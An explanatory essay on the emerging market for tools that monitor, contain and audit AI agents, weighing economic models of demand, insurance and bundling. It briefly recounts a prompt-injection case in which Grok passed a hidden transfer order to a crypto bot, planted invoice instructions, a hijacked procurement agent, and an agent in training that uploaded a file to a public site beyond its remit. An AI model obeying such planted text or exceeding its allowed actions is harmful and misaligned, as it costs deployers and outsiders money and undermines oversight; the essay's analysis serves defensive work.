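# The market for products that monitor, contain and audit autonomous AI agents

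## What is sold, who might buy it, and what would count as a stable market

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans its own steps and acts on other systems through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and handle bills, often with nobody checking each step. Some vendors now sell software that monitors agents, others sell software that contains them, and others audit them. It is not yet clear who would pay for these products, or whether they will become a market of their own, turn into features of larger software suites, or sell mainly because laws and insurers require them.

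### An invoice, a database and a payment

A company might use an agent that opens an emailed invoice, looks up the supplier in a database and sends a payment. Similar software already exists. In October 2025 the finance-software company Ramp added agents that automate invoice coding, approval and payment processing, according to PYMNTS's *Ramp Adds AI Agents for Invoice Processing*. The Payables Agent in Microsoft's business-management software, Business Central, reads a PDF invoice attached to an email, looks for the sender on the list of registered suppliers and drafts a purchase invoice, but it cannot post the invoice to the accounts.

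Such an agent can go wrong because someone tricks it or because it makes a mistake on its own. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a case of each, both involving cryptocurrency. In the first, an attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a Morse-code message and pass the transfer instruction hidden in it to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. In the second, an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding, about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. These cases show that agents can lose real money in both ways, but neither happened in a company's finance department, so they can't be used to estimate how often a typical buyer would have such losses.

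**Monitoring.** A monitoring product records and assesses what an agent does, and raises alerts. *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, describes the usual structure of such a record. It has one entry for the agent's whole run and, under that, an entry for each call to the language model and each use of a tool. For the invoice, there would be entries for reading the document, querying the database and making the payment. The default settings record the model's name, the amount of text processed and the time each step took, but omit prompts and tool arguments, which may contain sensitive data. A company that kept the defaults would know that its agent had used the payment tool, but not whom it had paid or how much.

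Recording everything creates a different problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that full logs grow very large and are often repetitive and loosely structured. It also describes a scenario close to the invoice example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert sounds, and the logs look legitimate, because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity. Buyers therefore need monitoring products to identify suspicious entries, which is much harder than recording them.

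A **containment** product limits what an agent can reach or do, and can block an action or stop the agent. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes one design, in which a gateway between the agent and its tools lets through only the requests that a written rule permits. The gateway sits outside the agent because language models do not reliably tell commands from data, so a sentence planted in an invoice can override an instruction in the agent's prompt. One sample rule from AWS lets an authorised user transfer funds only when the amount is below $10,000. That rule would block a $94,000 payment even if the agent had followed a planted instruction to make it.

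A payment of $9,400 to a fraudster goes through unless somebody has also written a rule listing approved recipients. The gateway also checks only the traffic that passes through it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* illustrates why this can matter with the case of an OpenAI agent in training that uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting site because its collaborators could not open the local copy. The software described in the paper can compare a recipient with a list, but it cannot yet extract the destination of a transfer from arbitrary Python or shell code. An agent that only fills in payment forms is therefore much easier to contain than one that writes programs.

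Monitoring and containment may be two settings of the same software. The AWS rule engine has one mode that only logs its decisions and another that enforces them. The IT company Classmethod, in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, advises customers to monitor in the logging mode before switching to enforcement. A seller that starts with one function can therefore add the other fairly cheaply.

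An **audit** is an examination by an outside party that ends in a report or certificate. For the company with the invoice agent, the closest product on sale is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched in 2025. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC helps the customer find and close gaps in its policies and safeguards, then attacks the agent with test cases such as planted instructions and attempts to provoke unsafe tool calls. The auditor then assesses the evidence against the standard. Sensiba, another accredited firm, adds that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. This process tests whether the company had working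 controls over payments, but it would not necessarily find last March's bad payment.

The security executive Lenny Zeltser is cautious about the certificate. He points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the customer decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. The customer also picks the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Its founders answer that AIUC itself would bear the losses from a badly certified agent.

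Another kind of audit examines the company that trained the underlying model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as rigorous outside checking of a leading AI company's safety and security claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. They set out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Their proposal does not cover firms that only use other people's models, but they argue that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. The invoice company's certificate would therefore depend partly on an audit that the company did not order and cannot inspect. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations, including AIUC, that would carry out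 or rely on such audits.

### Who would buy, and why

The company with the invoice agent is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses agents in its own work or services. It wants to avoid paying the wrong person, and to be able to prove afterwards to a customer or a court that it took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues argue that an independent audit helps with such proof because nobody has settled what reasonable care with AI requires. For deployers that sell their agents' work to others, Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to seek AIUC-1 would be customers asking for it.

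*Developers* are the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They want to find dangerous faults before those faults cause expensive incidents, and to prove their safety claims to businesses and public agencies that hesitate to buy from them. But a developer that pays for a thorough audit bears a cost that its rivals avoid if they make the same claims without one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of voluntary auditing.

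Insurers want to avoid covering losses they cannot price, so some have excluded harm from AI altogether. They also need evidence that settles a claim. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a scheme in which the insured party registers in advance what its agent may pay and to whom, and the insurer compares each disputed payment with that commitment. The verdict is the same whether a fraudster fooled the agent or the agent made a mistake. An insurer that wants such evidence may buy the monitoring itself or make the policyholder buy it.

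Governments run agents themselves, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written a standard for its government's own systems that includes real-time monitoring, human review at key stages and documented escalation paths. Governments also buy from companies that use AI. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a proposed clause for US government contracts that would require suppliers to keep all relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. Governments are also responsible for people who never agreed to deal with an agent.

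Three terms from economics recur in arguments over which of these buyers will pay.

An *externality* is a loss or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case from ABC News in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list. That customer had no say in how closely anyone supervised the assistant.

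A *credence good* is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. If the invoice company installs a monitoring product and sees no fraudulent payments for a year, it cannot tell whether the product worked or nobody attempted fraud.

*Bundling* means selling several products together for one price, so each adds little or nothing to the bill. Business Central customers get an activity timeline and approval workflows with the software, and may see no reason to pay another firm for similar features.

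### Who sells

*Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a guide from the US research institute RAND, lists off-the-shelf monitoring products. The suppliers include Langfuse and Arize, which specialise in AI; Datadog, New Relic and Dynatrace, which built their businesses on monitoring ordinary software; and Microsoft, Google, IBM and Amazon. RAND does not compare the products' performance. With this range of suppliers, the invoice company could choose a *specialist vendor*, whose main product is oversight of AI, or a *platform vendor*, a large supplier that sells many functions together.

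In December 2026, the network and security company F5 agreed to buy Zenity, a specialist in agent security (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). Some specialists sell what the research firm Gartner calls guardian agents, which are AI systems that supervise other AI agents. One such vendor wrote about the label in The Hacker News. Cloud suppliers start from a stronger position because the agents often already run on their machines. Amazon released its rule engine for general use on 3 March 2026 (AWS, 2026, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). Google Cloud's *Observability for AI agent developers* explains how to record an agent's reasoning steps and tool calls and study them in Google's own viewer. Model suppliers also provide data that monitoring products can use, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents can export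 records in the format that OpenTelemetry maintains.

Other firms sell audits. Schellman and Sensiba assess companies against AIUC-1, and BSI, the British standards body, advertises AIUC-1 certification in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR test the most advanced models, but their aims and funding differ from those of firms that depend on audit fees.

### A need is not yet a market

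Every company that lets an agent send payments needs some way to catch bad payments, but it may not buy a product to do it. Its own programmers can put a spending limit in the payment software. AWS warns that such scattered checks become hard to manage across many tools, but a firm with one invoice agent has few to manage. It can also read its agent's records in the Aspire Dashboard, a free viewer that OpenTelemetry uses for its own demonstration. Public bodies do part of the work too. Brundage and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

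The company can also give the agent less to do. Microsoft's agent drafts invoices and leaves the posting to people, which removes much of the danger without any supervising product. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance similarly recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also advises treating AI security as part of ordinary cyber security rather than as a separate discipline, and a security manager who follows that advice will probably ask the existing supplier first. But the guidance also describes gaps in the available tools and immature standards, so a specialist with a better product could still find buyers, at least until the larger suppliers match it.

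### Four conditions and three outcomes

Strong early sales would not settle much, because companies try many products once. A product category is stable when it meets four conditions:

1. Buyers have a recurring budget for it. A pilot project, or a rush of spending after an accident, does not count.
2. They buy it separately from the agent and from any wider suite, so that the invoice company could change its monitoring supplier and keep everything else.
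3. Independent sellers survive several contract renewals. If a platform vendor buys the leading specialist after two years, the product may live on and the investors may do well, but the condition fails.
4. Buyers and sellers agree on what it means for the product to work. For the invoice agent this might be the share of planted fraudulent invoices that the product stops, at a stated rate of false alarms.

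The fourth condition looks furthest from being met. The cyber agencies found that many existing tests of agent security give different results when the wording changes slightly, and only partly reflect real working conditions. AIUC-1 is an attempt at a common standard, but it lets the customer decide what counts as the agent.

The market could develop in three ways. If oversight were sold separately, the invoice company would keep a contract with an independent supplier because it judged the avoided losses to be worth the fee. If oversight became a feature of platforms, the company would get its payment limits and activity records from its cloud or accounting supplier. Oversight might then be very widespread but earn hardly any revenue of its own. Or the company might buy a certificate because a law, an insurance policy or a public contract required one.

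A market that depends on required purchases can still meet all four conditions. Large companies pay independent firms to audit their accounts every year, and the law is a major reason why. But customers in such a market might stop buying if the requirement disappeared, and a company that needs only the certificate has reason to look for the cheapest and least troublesome auditor. The three products could also fare differently. A cloud supplier can easily add a payment limit to a gateway it already runs, whereas an audit loses much of its value when the firm that sold the agent performs it.

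## Economic arguments that demand must grow

Economists and people in the industry have offered four reasons to expect that companies will spend more on watching agents as they give them more work. Each reason has some merit but depends on at least one step that could fail.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, begin with two costs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on human experts, whose time does not multiply in the same way. They write the second cost as

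cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the delay before anyone learns whether the result was right, and S is the expert's stock of experience. The delay varies enormously. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. A long delay is expensive even when nobody is actively checking, because somebody remains answerable for any error that has not yet come to light.

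The company with the invoice agent will notice a wrong total as soon as someone compares the invoice with the order. But it might not discover a payment to a fraudster posing as a supplier until the real supplier asks for its money two months later.

In the model, a company automates a task when an agent can do it for less than the human wage. It verifies the result when that costs less than a budget B, the most it will pay for safety on that task. The paper calls tasks that meet both conditions the Safe Industrial Zone, and tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the Runaway Risk Zone. People keep doing the rest, at least until computing gets cheaper.

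As computing power grows, the share of tasks that agents can do for less than a worker's wage rises towards 100%. The share that people can afford to check does not tend towards 100%, and it may shrink because experts gain their experience by doing routine work when they are young, and agents take over that work. If the average expert had half as much experience at the same wage, verification would cost twice as much. Experts' corrections can also become training data for later agents, which makes the experts easier to replace.

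Catalini and colleagues think this explains why the first popular AI products were chatbots and image generators, whose output a person can judge in seconds. For longer tasks, they advise companies to invest in monitoring, which shortens the delay t, and investors to fund the firms that build monitoring tools.

This may not translate into sales, because companies may decline to buy something scarce and expensive. The Runaway Risk Zone consists of tasks that companies hand to agents *without* affordable checking. A company's choice of budget B depends mainly on how much of the damage from a failure it expects to pay for. The budget also rises with the number of agents in use and falls as agents become better behaved. If the company expects to bear none of the damage, the budget drops to the minimum. Catalini and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and they want liability rules and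 compulsory insurance to push budgets up. Without such pressure, their model predicts more and more unchecked work, which is almost the opposite of a growing market.

Another difficulty is that AI can also do the checking. The paper allows for this by setting the cost of verification at the lower of the human cost and a machine cost that falls as computing power grows. If machine checkers are good enough, checking stops being scarce. Catalini and colleagues answer that a checker built like the agent will share its blind spots, so companies will become more confident but no safer. They represent this with a penalty factor far above one, but they assume its size rather than measure it.

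The size of the penalty matters a great deal to sellers of guardian agents, which are the kind of machine checker the paper warns about. If the penalty is large, many of these products work badly. If it is small, they work, but rival sellers can offer cheap machine checking too, and prices should fall. A seller is in a better position if its checker runs on a different family of models from the customer's agent, because the two are less likely to make the same errors. Catalini and colleagues recommend this kind of variety for high-stakes work.

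### Security budgets as a guide

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn makes a similar prediction by analogy with IT security, which makes up about 5 to 10% of the IT market. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which sells monitoring for coding agents, so the argument also supports his employer's business. He expects AI systems to do a growing part of the economy's work and the people overseeing them to need tools, so AI safety could also become a huge market. He considers agent monitoring the most obvious candidate because so many kinds of business will want to watch their agents.

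The percentage is the least certain part of this argument. In a longer version of the essay, Hobbhahn concedes that the share could be much lower if making AI systems behave as intended turns out to be easy, or much higher if AI becomes very capable and safety is the only remaining barrier to its use. Hobbhahn also accepts that nobody has yet confirmed broad demand for monitoring in practice.

It is also unclear whether the percentage should apply to the cost of running agents or to the wages they replace. Suppose an agent costs $50,000 a year to run and does work that used to cost $1 million in wages. Five to 10% is $2,500 to $5,000 of the running cost, but $50,000 to $100,000 of the wages. Hobbhahn leans towards the larger base and suggests that the potential market is a meaningful percentage of the entire economy. But the 5 to 10% for IT security is a share of IT spending, not of everything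 companies earn by using computers. If the price of automated work falls towards the cost of computing, as Catalini and colleagues expect, the gap between the two bases will grow.

Those who replied to Hobbhahn mostly discussed a different question, whether profitable products would do anything about the most extreme dangers of AI. Hobbhahn argues that some problems overlap. For example, a good method for catching a model that leaks company secrets might later help to catch a more capable model pursuing its own aims. Hobbhahn admits that a firm can get "pulled sideways" towards short-term profit. One respondent was less worried about this, arguing that successful companies often change direction, so a firm could begin with whatever sells and later use the money and staff for more important safety work.

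Another reply was that a "safety monitor" might in practice just make AI more dependable for business, so companies would deploy more of it and developers would earn more. A developer with no interest in safety might have built the same monitor anyway. This is a serious objection to monitoring as a safety strategy, but it is fairly encouraging for sales because it assumes that businesses want the product. It also implies that the agent's developer is a likely competitor.

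### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, start from what a company stands to lose, whereas a ratio taken from IT budgets gives no reason to spend 5% rather than 1%. They wrote their model for protecting a set of information, such as a customer list or an accounts payable ledger, but note that it can apply to other assets.

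Let v be the probability of a damaging incident in a given year if the company spends nothing extra, and L the loss if one happens. (The original model also includes the probability that anyone attacks at all, which is set to one here.) The company spends z on protection, and S(z) is the probability of an incident after it has done so. It chooses z to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

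S(z)L + z

In one form Gordon and Loeb consider, S(z) = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose α = 0.00001, and the invoice company puts the probability of a serious incident at v = 0.2 and the loss at L = $2 million. With no extra spending, its expected loss is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000.

The company should keep spending as long as the next dollar saves more than a dollar of expected loss. That saving is αvL/(αz + 1)². At z = 0 it is $4, so spending is clearly worthwhile at first. The best amount is the one at which the saving has fallen to exactly $1:

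(αz + 1)² = αvL = 4

so αz + 1 = 2, and z = $100,000. The probability of an incident then falls from 20% to 10%, and the expected loss from $400,000 to $200,000. Counting the cost of the protection, the company is $100,000 better off.

Changing one number at a time shows what would make demand grow.

| Change from the example | Best spend | Incident probability afterwards | Expected loss afterwards |
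|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 10% | $200,000 |
| Potential loss is $8 million | $300,000 | 5% | $400,000 |
| Each dollar buys four times the protection (α = 0.00004) | $75,000 | 5% | $100,000 |
| Initial incident probability is 5% | $0 | 5% | $100,000 |

Larger losses increase spending, although here a fourfold rise in the loss only triples spending. Better products can reduce spending, because the company gets the safety it wants for less money. A company that already has a low risk buys nothing, even though it still expects to lose $100,000. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) makes the same point about well-protected systems. A company whose agent only drafts invoices for a person to approve may well be in this position.

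Very high risk does not guarantee demand either. With another form of S(z), Gordon and Loeb find that optimal spending rises with vulnerability and then falls, because extremely vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. The equivalent agent would be so unreliable that the company would do better to switch it off than to supervise it.

The model's best-known result is that, for two broad families of S(z), the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss before spending. In the example, that ceiling is about $147,000. The company spends 25% of its expected loss, which is the highest share this particular formula can give. Gordon and Loeb say the best spend is usually well below the ceiling.

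*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the ceiling to AI agents. It recommends limiting the total budget for controlling their actions, including human review, automatic stops and records of agent activity, to about a third of the harm expected from those actions. It adds that an organisation that cannot reconstruct what its agents did cannot estimate the harm, and so cannot tell whether it is spending too much or too little. A company may therefore need some monitoring in place before it can set this budget.

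The 37% figure holds only under certain conditions, and several of them look doubtful for agents:

- **Returns must diminish in a particular way.** Each extra dollar must reduce the risk by less than the one before. That is not quite enough, however. According to *SECAdvisor* (2023), the proof of the rule requires the logarithm of S(z) to be convex, which means roughly that each extra dollar removes no larger a *percentage* of the remaining risk than the previous dollar did. A product that does nothing until the company has paid for a complete installation would break this condition. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) cites two papers with cases in which the 37% rule fails.
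- **The loss must be bearable.** Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average outcome. They exclude catastrophic losses, because a company that an incident could bankrupt would reasonably pay more than the average suggests.
- **The attacker must not respond.** In the model, spending changes the chance that an attack succeeds but has no effect on the attacks themselves. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that a company may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss, which would be $2 million in the example. The ceiling is therefore more believable for an agent's own mistakes than for fraud.
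- **The company must buy well.** *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the rule presupposes that the company finds the best protection available for each sum of money. Buyers who cannot tell which monitoring product works are unlikely to manage this.

Gordon and Loeb also treat spending as a single decision, but a stable market needs customers who pay every year. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the model over time. In the extended model, protection goes out of date, and attacks come in bursts because each one makes another more likely for a while. A company therefore has to keep spending to stay protected, and it has reason to spend more just after an attack. If agents and attacks on them change as quickly as other software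 threats, this is a better argument for recurring budgets than a comparison with IT spending.

### Using agents that would otherwise stay switched off

Gordon and Loeb count only avoided losses as a benefit. But a company that is too nervous to use an agent has no losses from it, and gives up whatever the agent would have earned. If oversight makes the company willing to use the agent, the oversight is worth paying for out of those earnings.

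Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to the adoption of AI by large companies, which know that the risks are business risks but lack the tools to deal with them. They express the value of an AI investment as

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the average expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (a measure of how widely it might vary) and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty.

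If an agent has an expected return of $300,000 and a standard deviation of $500,000, a company with λ = 0.7 would put its risk-adjusted value at $300,000 − 0.7 × $500,000, or −$50,000, and would not deploy it. A containment product that costs $60,000 and halves the standard deviation would raise that value to $240,000 − 0.7 × $250,000, or $65,000. The company would then deploy the agent, and would have paid up to $125,000 for the product. These figures are invented, but they show how oversight could pay for itself by making an agent worth deploying, even if it prevented none of the company's existing losses.

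This will produce sales only if companies are holding back and fear of what the agent might do is the reason. Both conditions are open to doubt. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that λ is low when enthusiasm for AI is high, so investors accept very uncertain returns. With λ = 0.3, the company in the example would value the unsupervised agent at $150,000 and use it straight away. The containment product would still be worth buying, since it would raise the value to $165,000, but the most the company would pay for it would fall from $125,000 to $75,000. Demand for reassurance may therefore be weakest during booms, when companies buy the most agents.

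Tomei and colleagues also let λ change with the gap between what AI companies know and what their customers know. A wider gap makes customers either more cautious or more reckless, depending on the sign of a parameter that they do not estimate. If it makes customers more reckless, better monitoring would show them dangers they had overlooked, and some might use fewer agents in response.

Even cautious customers may have other reasons to adopt agents. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, or promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. An indemnity doesn't make the agent less likely to fail, but it can remove the customer's reason to hold back. Competition can also override a customer's caution. Catalini and colleagues expect the pressure to automate to continue when checking is hard, so a company whose rivals already use unsupervised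 agents may decide that it cannot wait.

### Outsiders who ask for proof

A company that would never buy oversight for its own sake might buy it under outside pressure. Tomei and colleagues identify four channels for that pressure: insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and due diligence (the checks investors make before committing money). An insurer can charge a riskier company more. A large customer can refuse to buy from a supplier that fails its standards. The US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion, does this. AI companies that can show lower risk would then get capital on better terms and win more contracts, and their competitors would have to follow.

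Tomei and colleagues support this with cases from other industries. When use of Zoom's video calls surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, critics found weaknesses in its encryption. The company hired outside security firms, including Trail of Bits and NCC Group, and introduced end-to-end encryption. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, which cost BP $65 billion and more than half its market value, investors pressed the company to disclose its risks and change its safety practices.

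Outside pressure changed what both companies did, but in both cases it came after a public failure. Such pressure produces bursts of spending rather than recurring budgets.

Tomei and colleagues also calculate that if 1% of the assets held by hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds were used to encourage responsible AI, this could mobilise about $330 billion. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave $46 million to AI safety in 2023. The 1% is hypothetical, and the two amounts are different in kind, as the paper acknowledges. An investor who moves $1 billion from a careless AI company to a careful one spends nothing on monitoring or audits. The careful company might spend a little more on them to attract the money, but the paper does not estimate how much.

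All four channels depend on information that outsiders can compare. An insurer cannot price two agents differently, and a purchaser cannot choose between them, if each supplier reports its own measures in its own way. Tomei and colleagues therefore call for standard disclosures, such as the results of adversarial tests and the amount of computing devoted to safety. Without these, companies would meet the demand for proof as cheaply as possible, and could satisfy investors with impressive documents that reveal little. The paper calls this "safety washing" and compares it with the greenwashing that inconsistent standards allowed among environmental and social investment funds.

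Disclosure also costs small companies proportionally more. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs cut a start-up's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%, and they want lighter requirements for small firms. Lighter requirements seem sensible, but they would leave many small companies with little outside reason to buy an audit. Tomei and colleagues also see market pressure as a complement to regulation and don't expect it to protect society by itself.

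### Where the money could go instead

Even if all four arguments were right about the amount of oversight, companies selling separate oversight products could still receive very little of the money. In the Gordon–Loeb model, z includes any spending that reduces the risk, and Gordon and Loeb's example of a small increase is existing IT staff spending a little more time on security. Hobbhahn's list of useful tools includes Inspect and Docent, which non-profit bodies developed, so some demand may never produce revenue for companies.

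Catalini and colleagues advise most companies to rent AI models but keep their verification systems and data to themselves. They think checking is valuable partly because competitors cannot buy the same thing. They expect one of two arrangements when companies do pay someone else for it. Large platforms might sell the agent, the checking and a guarantee against losses as one product, or insurers might provide the guarantee while separate firms provide the measurements. Only the second has an obvious place for a specialist vendor, and the economic model gives no reason to expect it over the first.

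If oversight persuades nervous customers to use agents, the firm selling the agents gains the most from it. That firm can include monitoring in the price and recover the cost through higher sales, which a specialist cannot do. Independent firms benefit more when outsiders demand proof, but a company can compile many of the disclosures that Tomei and colleagues propose without hiring anyone.

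## Economic arguments that separate products will not last

Companies that sell oversight of AI agents as a separate product could fail even if the need for oversight grows. Customers may spend too little, be unable to tell which products are good, or use whatever oversight tools their main software supplier includes. Better agents might need less monitoring, and a few years with few serious incidents might persuade customers to stop paying. Each of these arguments has an answer, but most of the answers show only that companies need more oversight, not that they need to buy it from an independent seller.

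### Losses that fall on other people

In the Gordon–Loeb example, the invoice company faced a 20% chance of losing $2 million and did best by spending $100,000 on protection. That assumed the company would bear the whole loss. Suppose instead that half of it falls on outsiders, such as suppliers whose bank details leak and who then lose money to fraudsters. The company now counts only $1 million of the loss, and its best spend z satisfies

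(αz + 1)² = αv × $1 million = 2

so z is about $41,000. The total loss has not changed, so $100,000 is still the best amount for everyone taken together.

| | Company spends $41,000 | Company spends $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an incident | 14% | 10% |
| Company's expected loss | $141,000 | $100,000 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $141,000 | $100,000 |
| Company's total cost, with protection | $183,000 | $200,000 |
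| Everyone's total cost, with protection | $324,000 | $300,000 |

Spending less saves the company about $17,000 and costs outsiders about $41,000. If outsiders bore three quarters of the loss, the company would spend nothing.

This is an old problem in computer security. *Information Security Economics* compares an insecure PC on the internet to a coal fire, because other people bear some of the harm from both. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software that protects their own computers, but probably not even $1 to stop attackers using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), concluded that companies may rationally underinvest in cybersecurity, and thought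 the harm to others could be especially large when the company runs critical infrastructure. Catalini and colleagues expect the same of companies that deploy unverified agents, because those companies keep the gains while others share the risk.

The usual remedy is to make the party that can prevent the loss pay for it. Anderson compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In America, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until fraud became epidemic. American banks suffered much less fraud, and they spent less on security than the European banks because they spent the money more effectively. Liability may therefore make customers safer without increasing security vendors' revenue.

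Who is liable for an agent's actions also affects whether monitors are sold separately. Varian wanted network operators to pay for attacks launched from their networks, and Anderson notes that the operators could then press their customers to install protective software or include it in the subscription. Similarly, a law that made an agent's supplier liable would encourage the supplier to build in a monitor, while a law that made the invoice company liable for the agent it deploys would give that company a reason to compare monitors from different sellers. Either law would encourage more oversight, but independent sellers would benefit mainly when the deployer is liable.

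### When buyers cannot judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Anderson's version has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so buyers notice that they are getting only lemons, and the price drops to $1,000.

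If a company's agent causes an expected loss of $100 a year, a monitor that removes 80% of the loss is worth $80 a year to the company, and one that removes 40% is worth $40. If the company cannot tell the two apart, it will pay at most $60 for either, which is their average value. If the vendor of the better monitor needs $70 from each customer to cover its research and staff, it will leave the market, and the company will be left with the monitor worth $40.

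Unlike the owner of a good car, a vendor with a finished monitor has no reason to keep it off the market, because another copy costs almost nothing. The vendor is more likely to cut the research that keeps the product good, which customers could find harder to notice than products being withdrawn from sale.

TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) give the example of users who cannot tell good antivirus products from bad, and so might as well buy one for $10 as a better one for $20. Anderson adds that managers often knowingly buy inferior products from well-known suppliers because nobody gets fired for it. A platform vendor can therefore win customers from a specialist even when the vendor's monitor is worse and costs the same.

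Security vendors may not know how well their own products work. *The Market for Silver Bullets* compares security with several kinds of market in which information is poor, and *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the Financial Cryptography blog, argues that vendors are as ignorant as their customers. The post cites Forrester research in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. That shows ignorance among buyers more than among sellers. But if the post is right, asking vendors to be honest will not help much, because an honest vendor that doesn't know its monitor is bad will still recommend it, and somebody would have to test the monitor to find out.

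Even incomplete test results seem to help. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people complete tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and let them hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well it would cope with new cases. Some participants saw neither score, while others saw only the accuracy score. Those who saw the accuracy score avoided the lemons at high rates. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, but it shrank when lemons dominated the pool.

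Showing people the accuracy score did not persuade them to use AI more often. Another group that saw both scores still handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and this caution cost them about 20% of what they could have earned. Disclosure may therefore help a good monitor take customers from a bad one, but do less to persuade companies without a monitor to buy one.

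The experiment was also easier than buying a monitor, because its participants learned how well a system had performed after using it. The invoice company cannot tell whether a quiet year means that the monitor worked. It could test the monitor by planting fraudulent invoices and counting how many it catches, but a small company would more likely rely on someone else's tests. Anderson warns against letting the vendor pay for them. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, vendors could look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. The scheme had not worked satisfactorily in any of the half a dozen or so disputed cases in which Anderson had been involved.

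Good public tests would create work for independent testers, provided the testers stayed honest. They would also help specialist vendors whose monitors are better than a platform's. If the platform's monitor scored just as well, the tests would remove one of the few remaining reasons to buy a separate one.

### A better product against a free one

Suppose a company can judge the quality of monitors perfectly. Without a monitor, its agent causes $100 of expected loss a year. The agent's platform includes a monitor that removes 60% of that loss, and a specialist sells one that removes 80%. If the company had no other monitor, the specialist could charge up to $80 a year. But the platform's monitor already cuts the expected loss to $40, and the specialist's would cut it to $20, so the specialist can charge at most the $20 difference.

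The specialist has the better product, but the most it can charge has fallen by three quarters. If the platform improves its monitor until it removes 75% of the loss, that maximum drops to $5. The specialist's costs do not fall with its price, so a specialist that needs $30 per customer cannot survive in either case.

Economic theory suggests that this problem is worse for software than for most products. *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) studied goods that cost almost nothing to copy. It found that a company selling a large bundle can discourage a rival with a single product from entering its market, even if the rival has lower costs or better quality. A bundler can also enter another company's market by adding a product to its bundle, and may drive that company out. This could weaken the specialist's incentive to innovate, since the bundler may end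 up with most of the profit.
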